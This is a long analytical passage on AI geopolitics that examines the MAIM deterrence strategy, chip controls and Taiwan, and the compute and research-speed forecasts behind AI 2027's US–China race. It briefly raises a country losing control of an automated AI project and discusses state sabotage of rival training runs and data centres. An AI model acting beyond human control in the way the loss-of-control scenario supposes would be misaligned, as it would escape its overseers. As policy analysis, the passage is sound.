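Aschenbrenner recognised in a note that countries would have a strong incentive to disable each other's clusters before anyone pulled too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues build their whole strategy on that incentive. They call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. The argument runs as follows:

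1. A country could hand AI research over to AI systems entirely. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year.
2. The country might lose control of the result, which would endanger everyone. If it kept control, it might gain enough power to dominate every other country, including those with nuclear weapons.
3. Both outcomes threaten the rival's survival, so the rival has good reason to act before the project succeeds.
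4. The rival has several ways to stop it. It can start with spying and secret interference in training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. As a last resort it can bomb the data centres or threaten other targets.
5. The leader can't reliably prevent this. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and insiders and hackers could still get in.
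6. If both governments understand all this, neither will try to dominate the other through superintelligence.

Under this argument, having more chips doesn't protect a country from attack. Concentrating them in one place could increase the risk, because it gives the rival an obvious target. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the idea of an American "Manhattan Project" in the desert for this reason.

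*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments agree in advance on which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection. The standoff would be temporary. The hope is that countries would eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

Superintelligence Strategy, by Hendrycks and colleagues, also rejects Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the AI companies against China. Complete protection could take years, and at most American AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. Driving them out would damage the companies, and the tighter secrecy would alarm Beijing. The paper calls only for security good enough to stop terrorists.

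### What it wants done about chips and Taiwan

Hendrycks and colleagues still care a great deal about chips. Like Heim at RAND, they tie a country's economic power to the number of AI workers it can run. They want governments to track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres and check that supposedly scrapped chips were out of use. New firmware could estimate a chip's location and shut it down if it was in the wrong country.

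The main purpose of the chip controls in Superintelligence Strategy is to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. The paper also favors China guarding its own chips, since China shares that interest.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in the next decade in double digits. An invasion could cut off the West's supply of new AI chips while China kept its own factories, and the paper warns that this could give China a decisive advantage. It therefore calls for subsidies for advanced chip plants in the United States and other Western countries.

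That reversal would probably take years. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14 million H100e and China about 2 million. If no new chips reached America and Huawei kept producing at its expected 2026 rate, China would need about 14 years to catch up. If Huawei doubled its output every year, China would need about four, but the memory shortage makes that unlikely. The case for factories outside Taiwan is still strong, because losing Taiwan's supply would stop most of the growth in American compute long before China caught up.

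### Whether a rival could see and strike in time

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to keep countries from fully automating AI research, which is hard to detect from outside. Satellites can spot a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing the next model. A rival would need spies or hackers to find out. Hendrycks and colleagues think most companies are easy to break into today, because an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough.

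Aschenbrenner's security plan would make it much harder. The two strategies conflict directly because the secrecy that protects a lead could leave the rival guessing, and a frightened government might attack on bad information.

Governments may also have very little time to act. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says such schemes assume that governments can detect dangerous progress and stop it before it produces AI smarter than humans. Abecassis argued that automated research might produce such AI in only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections give months to years. If progress did prove too fast, they say, countries could agree on an earlier warning line, backed by inspections.

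Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that AI deterrence is unlike nuclear deterrence. A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows one reason. In its model of a nuclear standoff, striking first is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails and I is a loss the attacker suffers either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, attacking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about 12 when π is 90%, or 910 when π is 10%. Weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make attacking very unattractive. The paper argues that an AGI race lacks this protection because the loser would be unable to retaliate.

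Hendrycks and Khoja reject this criticism, saying that MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating afterwards. But their version seems to have a problem under the same formula. Let π be the chance that a project survives sabotage, I its cost and D any extra punishment. If the only penalty is losing the project, D is zero and the threshold is I/π. A project with a 10% chance of survival would then be worth trying for any prize worth more than ten times its cost, as world domination easily would be.

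Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND made a similar objection: a country that gives up a project ends up about as badly off as one that loses it to sabotage, so the threat may not deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would come in stages, and that protecting a project against it would be expensive and slow. A government that continued anyway would reveal its intentions and could face harsher measures. They also say MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence altogether, for example by pushing countries towards less dangerous methods.

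Even a successful strike might not achieve much. The largest American data centre has about 1.2 million H100e, less than a tenth of the American total. If the code and weights survived elsewhere, the project could move to other sites. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe, targeted damage, even in wars between countries skilled at them. If AI made computer systems harder to hack, missiles might be the only effective threat left, and they would risk nuclear escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would carry such risks, and that agreed rules and inspections would reduce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't tell whether a race or a system of deterrence is more likely to end in nuclear war.

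Deterrence would also get harder with time, because better algorithms let smaller clusters do the same work. If compute needs keep halving at the same rate, a training run that needs a million H100e today will need about 16,000 in four years, and a rival would find the smaller cluster much harder to spot. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary, meant to hold for some years while countries build a system they can verify.

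## AI 2027's chip forecast and its single Chinese project

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen et al., April 2025) describes the compute gap in more detail than any other scenario. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, month by month as it automates AI research. OpenBrain's systems outperform the best human programmers in March 2027 and reach superintelligence in December. Its main foreign rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company that ends up with almost all of China's AI chips.

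Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, who has an outstanding record in forecasting competitions, wrote AI 2027 with colleagues. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They called 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later, and said their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it.

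The chip numbers come from *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement by Romeo Dean, one of the scenario's five writers. It estimates how many chips the world will make and who will use them. Dean describes these estimates as uncertain but informed.

### From 10 million to 100 million H100e

Dean estimated that the world had about 10 million H100e in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027, growing about 2.25 times a year. He got this rate by multiplying the annual growth in the area of AI silicon produced (1.65 times) by the annual growth in computing power per unit of area (1.35 times).

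| Year | Area produced (H100-sized chips) | Compute per unit of area (H100 = 1) | New compute (H100e) | World stock at year's end (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.5 million | 0.9 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 9 million | 1.22 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 16 million | 1.64 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 25 million | 2.4 | 60 million | 100 million |

Dean took the efficiency rate of 1.35 from the historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected the Rubin chip, the standard for 2027, to do six times as much arithmetic as an H100 with about 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5-fold improvement per unit of area in three years, or a factor of about 1.35 a year.

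Dean based the production rate on the slowest steps in the supply chain, which were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Printing the circuits wasn't a limit, because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023. TSMC planned to expand packaging capacity by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and SK Hynix expected demand for its memory to grow at a similar rate. Dean thought both companies would instead double their capacity each year. He divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and newer memory has taller stacks, which left production growing by a factor of about 1.65 a year. He expected printing to become the limit after 2027 and growth to slow to a factor of about 1.25 a year.

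The forecast counts only chips that score at least 4,000 on a standard measure of processing performance, on which an H100 scores about 15,800. An H20 is worth about 0.15 H100e and would score about 2,400, so the forecast excludes the roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought. Including them would raise China's share of the world total at the end of 2025 by only about one percentage point.

### How China keeps up with a flat share

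Dean expected China to use 12–14% of the world's AI compute throughout the period. He estimated that the four largest Chinese internet companies had 9% of the world's chips at the end of 2024. He then added half of the 9% owned outside the United States and China, because many of those chips were in Malaysia and Singapore and he thought Chinese companies were renting them or smuggling them into China. The total, just under 14%, estimates what China can use, so it is comparable to ChinaTalk's broad count of about 14%, not to Epoch AI's count by owner of just over 5%.

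Dean thought several trends would roughly cancel out. Export controls would make chips harder to get, but weak enforcement would let smuggling continue, and Chinese factories would produce large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's.

In 2024, most of China's compute served ordinary business, such as recommending videos and products, but Dean expected 90% of it to go to AGI development by the end of 2027. He gives the 2024 figure for AGI development as 20% in one passage and 40% in another. Only 20% fits his totals, since 20% of China's 14% share is about 3% of the world's compute. By the end of 2027, he expected AGI development in China to use 12% of the world's compute.

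The compute for China's AGI effort grows about 47-fold, from about 255,000 H100e (3% of 8.5 million) to 12 million (12% of 100 million), while China's national share stays flat. The compute of OpenAI, Dean's example of the leading company, grows about 43-fold, from 460,000 H100e to 20 million.

In AI 2027's forecast, OpenAI has about 1.7 times as much compute as all Chinese AGI work combined from 2024 to 2027. Several companies share the Chinese AGI compute in 2024, but a single project has it by late 2027.

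### DeepCent and the zone at Tianwan

In *AI 2027*, China begins pooling its chips in mid-2026. Its leader decides that the country must not lose the race and starts to nationalize AI research. Chinese companies first share information, and over the following year their best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. The government also sets up a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge data centre and secure housing for the researchers.

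AI 2027 measures the centralization of China's compute in two ways. The share used by the collective, wherever the chips are, is almost 50% in mid-2026 and nearly 100% by August 2027, when the only chips left out are at sites that China considers too exposed to American cyberattacks. The share physically located in the zone rises from nothing in December 2025 to 40% in February 2027 and 70% in December 2027.

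China doesn't need to move its old chips to concentrate its compute in the zone, because its total is growing so fast. In AI 2027, more than 80% of new chips go to the zone from mid-2026. Dean's figures imply a world stock of about 27 million H100e at that point, of which China's 12% share is 3.2 million. By the end of 2027 the same share is 12 million, a gain of 8.8 million. If the zone started empty and received exactly 80% of the new chips, it would have about a third of China's compute in February 2027 and 59% in December. Reaching the scenario's 70% by December would take about 95% of the new chips, a very high share for a government to divert from companies that also need to serve customers.

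The zone would then have about 8.4 million H100e. It would need about 5 gigawatts at the average power use in Dean's forecast, and more with less efficient Chinese chips. This is presumably why AI 2027 puts the zone next to what it calls the largest nuclear plant in the world.

### Five to one between countries, two to one between projects

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. AI Futures Project, the group behind it, replied with *Why America Wins*, which argues that compute would keep China three to six months behind through 2028. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and expects little change through 2027.

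The ratio between the leading American and Chinese projects is much smaller. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. The AI Futures Project expected the American leader to reach 15–20% by 2027, while the other American companies kept their own chips. China would have 15% of the world's compute and put 10 percentage points of that into one project, DeepCent. The American leader would have 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as DeepCent.

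Under the rough formula from the first section, a five-to-one compute ratio corresponds to a lag of about 19 months. A ratio of 1.5 or 2 to 1 corresponds to about five to eight months, which is close to the lag in the scenario.

The AI Futures Project regards these assumptions as generous to China. Under them, the United States enforces its chip controls poorly and hardly pools its compute, while China pools most of its own within about a year. The table shows how the gap changes if China pools a smaller share or has less compute to pool. Each cell gives the compute of an American leader with 15–20% of the world total, relative to that of the Chinese project.

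| China's national share | Two-thirds pooled | Half pooled | A quarter pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **15%** | 1.5–2 to 1 | 2–2.7 to 1 | 4–5.3 to 1 |
| **10%** | 2.3–3 to 1 | 3–4 to 1 | 6–8 to 1 |
| **5%** | 4.5–6 to 1 | 6–8 to 1 | 12–16 to 1 |

The three rows roughly match the three ways of counting China's chips: everything it can use, everything inside the country, and only those it bought legally or Huawei made. If China had a 5% share and pooled half of it, the American leader would have six to eight times as much compute as the Chinese project, equivalent to about 21 to 24 months by the same formula. The scenario's close race therefore requires both a high estimate of China's compute and fast, nearly complete pooling.

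It also depends on the American side. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about 8.5% of the world total. A Chinese project with 10% of the world total would already have had more compute than OpenAI.

By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. The White House also draws up a plan to pool chips, by seizing the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. This would raise OpenBrain's share to 50% and restore a five-to-one ratio between its compute and China's.

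### Huawei's CloudMatrix and the missing Chinese factories

Some readers objected that Dean had ignored China in his estimate of chip production. His model covers TSMC and the main memory makers but no Chinese factory. A week after *AI 2027* came out, Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips so closely that they can share memory. China previously had no comparable system. Such links are important for quickly running large models that reason at length before answering, as the scenario's automated researchers do.

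The AI Futures Project answered that Huawei could match Nvidia's performance only at a much higher cost. Huawei's CloudMatrix needed about twice as much silicon and memory for the same performance, so it might cost twice as much to make. Huawei was also still using processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung. Its disadvantage could grow if it had to rely on China's SMIC and CXMT instead, because SMIC's chips perform worse and a smaller share of them work.

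Chinese companies were also spending only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. If they spent it all on systems that cost twice as much for the same compute, they would add an eighth as much compute. But they also buy and smuggle Nvidia chips, and the AI Futures Project estimated that export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive overall. At that price, American companies would add 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies. The group concluded that the five-to-one gap would stay the same size, but on these figures it would slowly widen.

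The objection is partly fair. Dean did include Chinese chips in his estimate of who would have the world's compute, and he noted that SMIC was years behind in efficiency. But he gave no separate figure for Chinese production, so readers can't tell how much of the 12% depends on it.

The reply has held up well so far, since Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. A proper estimate of Huawei's output would have made Dean's forecast easier to check but would barely have changed the world total.

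### What a later intelligence explosion would change

The AI Futures Project accepts that its argument is weaker the later the intelligence explosion comes, and that China would be in a strong position if it came in the 2030s. If the United States keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, the group expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030, and China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict controls that also covered equipment and components could delay this chip production until the late 2030s. China's ability to build power plants quickly would also matter more by the 2030s, although the group thinks the United States can find enough electricity for 2027 and 2028.

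Which country has the advantage therefore depends heavily on when the intelligence explosion happens, and the scenario's forecast for that date changed several times in 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantities they had forecast was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised this to about 75%. At the slower pace, and allowing for slower growth in training compute and staff, the scenario's run from automated coding to superintelligence would take place between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Lifland's own median forecast for automated coding was in the early 2030s, which would have put the crucial period in the decade that favours China.

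Their timelines then got shorter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because AI systems were completing longer programming tasks than expected. In July the group published another scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if governments hadn't intervened. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave timelines only slightly shorter than those in the spring update.

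The biggest change came on 10 November, after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the original scenario reaches five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI.

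The blogger Zvi is less convinced, and in *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that both the scenario and the newer forecasts greatly overestimate the length of tasks AI can complete in real research. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than in benchmark tests. The November forecast also depends heavily on one report about one company, and the same forecasters' August model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by that date below 4%.

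If they are right this time, the intelligence explosion will begin while China still depends on foreign chips and memory. If Naam is right, China will have more time to catch up, but may need more than a few extra years. If the memory shortage holds Huawei to about 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028, as Epoch AI thinks it could, China would have to expand production extremely fast after that to close the chip gap by 2030.

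### The forecast at the end of 2026

Dean's forecast of the world's total chip stock was about right. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, compared with his forecast of 18 million. Adding the 23 million it expects from Nvidia in 2026 gives 43 million, which exceeds his forecast of 40 million even without chips from Google and other companies. Many of these chips have not yet been installed, but Dean also based his estimates on shipments, so sales are the fair comparison.

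Dean was also close on the leading company's compute. His figures for the second half of 2025 imply that it would be using about 1.6 million H100e, just below OpenAI's 1.7 million. His forecast for the size of training runs is more doubtful. He expected a run four times the size of the one for the early-2025 model in his forecast to finish in February 2026. That month, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that no company had yet done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but they were very unsure because companies publish so little about training.

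AI 2027's forecast of a 12–14% share for China fits the broad count for the end of 2025, but China's share has probably fallen below that since. ChinaTalk estimates that China could use about 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025. To reach 12% of 43 million H100e, or about 5.2 million, it would have needed another 2.4 million in 2026. Huawei's expected output covers about 0.9 million of that. The remaining 1.5 million is as much as all the compute ChinaTalk estimates China had smuggled or was renting abroad by the end of 2025. Smaller Chinese chipmakers could supply some of it, but not nearly enough.

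No good public evidence shows that China has pooled its chips as AI 2027 describes. Large Chinese companies are reportedly still ordering Nvidia chips separately, and Beijing has discouraged them from taking H200s. If Beijing were trying to fill a giant central data centre, it would have had a strong reason to let the H200s in, though it might still have kept them out to protect Chinese chipmakers.

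A zone like Tianwan would be hard to hide. On Dean's figures, China would have about 4.8 million H100e at the end of 2026. The zone would need 40% of that, or 1.9 million, which is more than the largest American data centre has today. Huawei's site at Horinger has 81,000 H100e. The scenario doesn't reach 40% until February 2027, so the deadline hasn't quite passed, but China would have to be hiding an enormous building project to meet it. It could more easily have companies secretly share chips and research across existing sites, which satellite images wouldn't reveal.

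So far, Dean's forecast has done well on the quantity of chips and the leading American company's share. It has done least well on the part that keeps the race close. Without the pooling, and with China's share probably falling, the leading American project should have well over twice the compute of the leading Chinese project by the time an American company has 15–20% of the world's compute.

### How Europe 2031 changed the forecast

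Europe 2031 uses much of Dean's method but assumes slower growth. According to its compute forecast, the AI Futures Project's 2025 figures implied 435 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts by 2031, with annual growth slowing from about 2.2 times today to 1.25 times. The main constraint is the supply of ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which Dean had expected to matter only after 2027.

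Europe 2031 checked its total by estimating what those machines could produce. The world might have about 700 of them by 2031, enough in theory to make 780–870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onwards. If half of their capacity went to AI chips, they would make 390–430 gigawatts, slightly more than the forecast needs.

Europe 2031 also starts from a higher level, putting the world at about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026, which Dean expected a year later. His estimate of computing power at the beginning of 2026 was close to Europe 2031's, so either the chips use more electricity than he assumed or the two forecasts count data-centre capacity differently.

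Europe 2031 forecasts that China's share of compute, measured in gigawatts, will rise from 11.5% to about 15% by 2031, while the United States will have a bit less than 70%. According to an earlier draft of the forecast, the AI Futures Project's unpublished update gave the United States 84% and China 16% by the end of the decade. Europe 2031 kept the Chinese figure but gave more of the rest to Europe and other regions, where companies have announced large data centres.

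China's share would be less than 7% in H100e if Chinese hardware were still only 40% as efficient as hardware elsewhere. Europe 2031 also divides compute only by region, so it doesn't show how much of China's share a single project would control.

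## How AI 2027 turns more chips into faster research

By August 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has twice as many chips as DeepCent and improves its algorithms two and a half times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated such speeds in *Takeoff Forecast*, relying on small surveys of AI researchers and, as they admit, a good deal of intuition.

### What the multiplier measures

AI 2027 measures research speed with an *AI R&D progress multiplier*, which compares a project's algorithmic progress using AI researchers with its progress using humans alone. With a multiplier of 10, a project improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in ten weeks with only human researchers. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, so it can be far lower than the speedup AI brings to writing code.

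The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up total progress by a factor of (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, which they round to 5.

"About half" fits the published estimates reasonably well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, and estimates of algorithmic progress range from three- to tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for about 40% to 60% of progress. A multiplier of 10 on algorithmic progress then speeds up total progress by a factor of about 5 to 6.5.

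The multiplier is a relative speed, so a project with a huge multiplier can still run out of things to discover. If human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year, a project with a multiplier of 100 would halve it every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five or ten times before reaching the limits of what better algorithms can do.

### Where the leading company's chips go

Dean estimated how the leading company divides its compute. The last column assumes that it races ahead instead of slowing down.

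| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| **Average compute (H100e)** | 250,000 | 4 million | 15 million |

Compute for experiments grows from about 10,000 H100e to more than 5 million. The company could run more AI researchers instead, but Dean keeps their share of compute at 6% because running more would leave them too few chips to test their ideas.

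That 6% is still enough to run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model. Dean calculated that 1,000 of the specialised chips he expects in 2027 could run about 440,000 copies at 45 tokens (pieces of words) a second, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. He assumed a compromise between number and speed, with about 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year.

Dean calls this budget a best guess, and the 2024 column already looks doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that about 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. You (2025) counted any training that didn't directly produce a public model as an experiment, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Dean's. But if the estimate is even roughly right, experiments already took much more than 4% of compute, which leaves less room to expand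 them by moving chips from other uses.

Dean's forecast probably also had companies running AI researchers on a large scale too early. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have been 1% or less at the start of the year. Dean's figure for 2025 was 3% of all compute. OpenAI's share could have reached his figures very quickly after that.

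### Why a thousandfold workforce gives only 25-fold progress

The bottleneck already appears when AI automates only the coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100-fold, but overall research speeds up only about fivefold because researchers must still choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. The company gets this fivefold gain by using its chips better. It can temporarily give all its experiment compute to its most promising team, catch bugs before they ruin a run, and stop failing experiments early.

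The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which does the whole job. The company can run 30 times as many of them as it has human researchers, each 30 times as fast and as good as its best human. This is the roughly thousandfold workforce, since 30 × 30 is 900. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate its effect in four steps:

1. Working 30 times as fast leaves each researcher with a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a tenfold cut in compute leaves research at 40% of its speed, and extend this to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
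2. Having 30 times as many researchers triples the speed, because they can design and monitor experiments more carefully.
3. Making every researcher as good as the best multiplies it by another 2.5.
4. Copies of one model share the same blind spots, which cuts the speed by roughly half.

The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. They settle on 25.

The evidence for these steps is thin. Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was 60%, and lowered it to 40% because work at the leading companies needs more compute. The factor of 2.5 comes from eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The first step also contains a small arithmetic error. Their formula gives 26%, not 22%, but correcting it raises the factor only from 7 to about 8.

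A separate survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies produced a similar estimate of 24, after adjustments. A third method, which extended the one behind the fivefold estimate for coders, produced 417, but Kokotajlo and Lifland set that result aside because it felt too high. They may well be right, but if so, their fivefold estimate for coders also deserves some suspicion.

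These multipliers determine how long the intelligence explosion lasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland think human researchers would need about 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one that is vastly better than any human, with an 80% range of 2.3 to 380 years. As the multiplier rises from 25 to 250, those 19 years shrink to about four months. Three professional forecasters they consulted expected this step to take about a year.

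### Whether Chinese talent could make up for fewer chips

The AI Futures Project uses the 25-fold estimate to argue that talent can't make up for China's compute shortage. If a thousandfold larger and better workforce speeds up progress only 25-fold, a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". The group also doubts that China has such an advantage, because American companies recruit worldwide.

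The survey figures don't support this argument very well. If 30 times as many researchers triple the speed of research, four times as many should raise it by about 57%. On the same figures, halving the compute cuts speed by only 24%. A project with half the chips and four times the talent would therefore be about 19% faster than its rival.

The AI Futures Project has stronger evidence in its claim that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much the company gains from a little more of that input. At six to one, labour makes up about 14% of the combined spending, so 1% more researchers would add only about 0.14% to research effort. However, some of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so the ratio for research should be lower. Cunningham and colleagues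 also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

The table shows how fast a project with half the leader's compute would work under each assumption, relative to the leader.

| Evidence | Equal talent | Twice the talent | Four times the talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Takeoff Forecast* surveys | 76% | 95% | 119% |
| Salaries are a third of spending | 63% | 79% | 100% |
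| Compute costs six times as much as labour | 55% | 61% | 67% |

So talent could matter a lot while humans do most of the research. The case that it matters little is much stronger once AI systems take over, because hundreds of thousands of AI researchers would make a few thousand extra people nearly irrelevant, and a country needs chips to run those AI researchers. But human talent wouldn't stop mattering immediately. In June 2027, when OpenBrain already has a multiplier of 10, removing its human researchers would still slow its research by half.

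### OpenBrain at 25x and DeepCent at 10x

In August 2027, OpenBrain makes 25 months of ordinary algorithmic progress each month and DeepCent makes 10. DeepCent is two months behind, which equals 20 months of ordinary progress when measured at DeepCent's own speed, as leads were earlier. The gap grows by another 15 months of ordinary progress every month.

| Time | OpenBrain's advantage in ordinary progress | Time DeepCent needs to cover it |
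|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 20 months | 2 months |
| One month later | 35 months | 3.5 months |
| Two months later | 50 months | 5 months |
| Three months later | 65 months | 6.5 months |

With fixed multipliers, DeepCent never catches up unless OpenBrain stops. The lead grows by a month and a half every month.

"Two months behind" could instead mean that DeepCent is where OpenBrain was two months earlier. This fits the scenario well, because OpenBrain's multiplier in June was 10, the same as DeepCent's in August. If OpenBrain's multiplier then rose smoothly to 25, OpenBrain made about 33 months of ordinary progress in those two months, and DeepCent would need 3.3 months to make the same progress at its August speed.

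Including compute growth hardly changes the result. The overall speeds become 13 and 5.5 times the ordinary pace, and after one month a two-month lead grows to 3.4 months instead of 3.5.

The largest omission is that both multipliers change over time. OpenBrain's reaches 50 in September, yet DeepCent is only two months behind in October. DeepCent could stay that close if it followed OpenBrain's path two months later and reached a multiplier of 25 in October, but it would have to accelerate just as quickly with half the chips. That is hard to reconcile with AI 2027's judgement that the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

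The multipliers may also overstate DeepCent's speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure every company's AI systems as if they were working with OpenBrain's staff and compute. By that definition, DeepCent's 10x is the speed its AI systems could reach with OpenBrain's chips, and its real speed would be lower. AI 2027 seems to use the number more loosely, since it says DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace mainly because it has less compute.

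The sum also ignores leaked ideas, further theft and the limits of better algorithms. All three would help DeepCent.

### Can chips be decisive and the explosion still be fast?

AI 2027 depends on compute being scarce enough for America's chip lead to matter, but not so scarce that AI researchers have nothing to do. These requirements are in tension. If experiments are a severe bottleneck, the side with more chips has a real advantage, but having a thousand times more researchers speeds up research very little. If experiments are only a mild bottleneck, research speeds up greatly, but a project that can run fewer of them isn't far behind.

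A simple formula for the trade-off is research speed = W^(1−a) × E^a, where W is the size of the workforce, E is the compute for experiments, and a is the weight of experiments, between 0 and 1.

| Weight of experiments | Speed-up from 1,000 times the workforce | Speed with half the experiment chips | Speed with half of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 178-fold | 84% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 71% | 50% |
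| 0.75 | 5.6-fold | 59% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 2-fold | 54% | 50% |

The last column largely supports AI 2027, despite the conflict in the middle columns. AI researchers run on chips too, so a project with half the leader's chips can run only half as many AI researchers and half as many experiments. It works at half the speed whether or not experiments are the bottleneck. The survey figures in *Takeoff Forecast* imply a slightly smaller slowdown, to about 61% of the leader's speed.

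A fast intelligence explosion reduces the value of having more chips at a given moment. At the earlier rate, where the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a twofold advantage in compute is worth eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress. A project with a multiplier of 1.5 needs more than five months to make that up, but DeepCent at 10x needs only 24 days. America would therefore have to use its chips to keep its research faster, because a project with half as many chips could soon match the models America could train on any given day.

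The formula could overstate how much a large workforce speeds up research. It assumes that adding workers always helps, but each experiment may need a fixed amount of compute, however clever its designers are. In that case, adding workers would eventually stop speeding up research. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute in AI research, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive.

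### The evidence on bottlenecks

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the dispute using a number called r, which is how many times the value of AI research labour doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Even without new chips, software improvements come faster and faster if r is above 1, but they keep slowing down if it is below 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland put r at about 4. Tom Davidson, who has more recently published with the research group Forethought, put it at 2 in 2022 and later lowered his estimate to 1.2. He gave a 50% chance that fully automated AI research would produce three years of normal progress in one year. That would be very fast, but still far slower than the progress in AI 2027.

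Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, think r is near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. They expect better software to raise AI's efficiency less than tenfold before progress slows. At 25 times the ordinary pace, OpenBrain would exhaust a tenfold gain, which is about 27 months of ordinary progress, in about a month. DeepCent, at 10 times the ordinary pace, would reach the same point less than four months later. After that, the race would depend on who had more chips.

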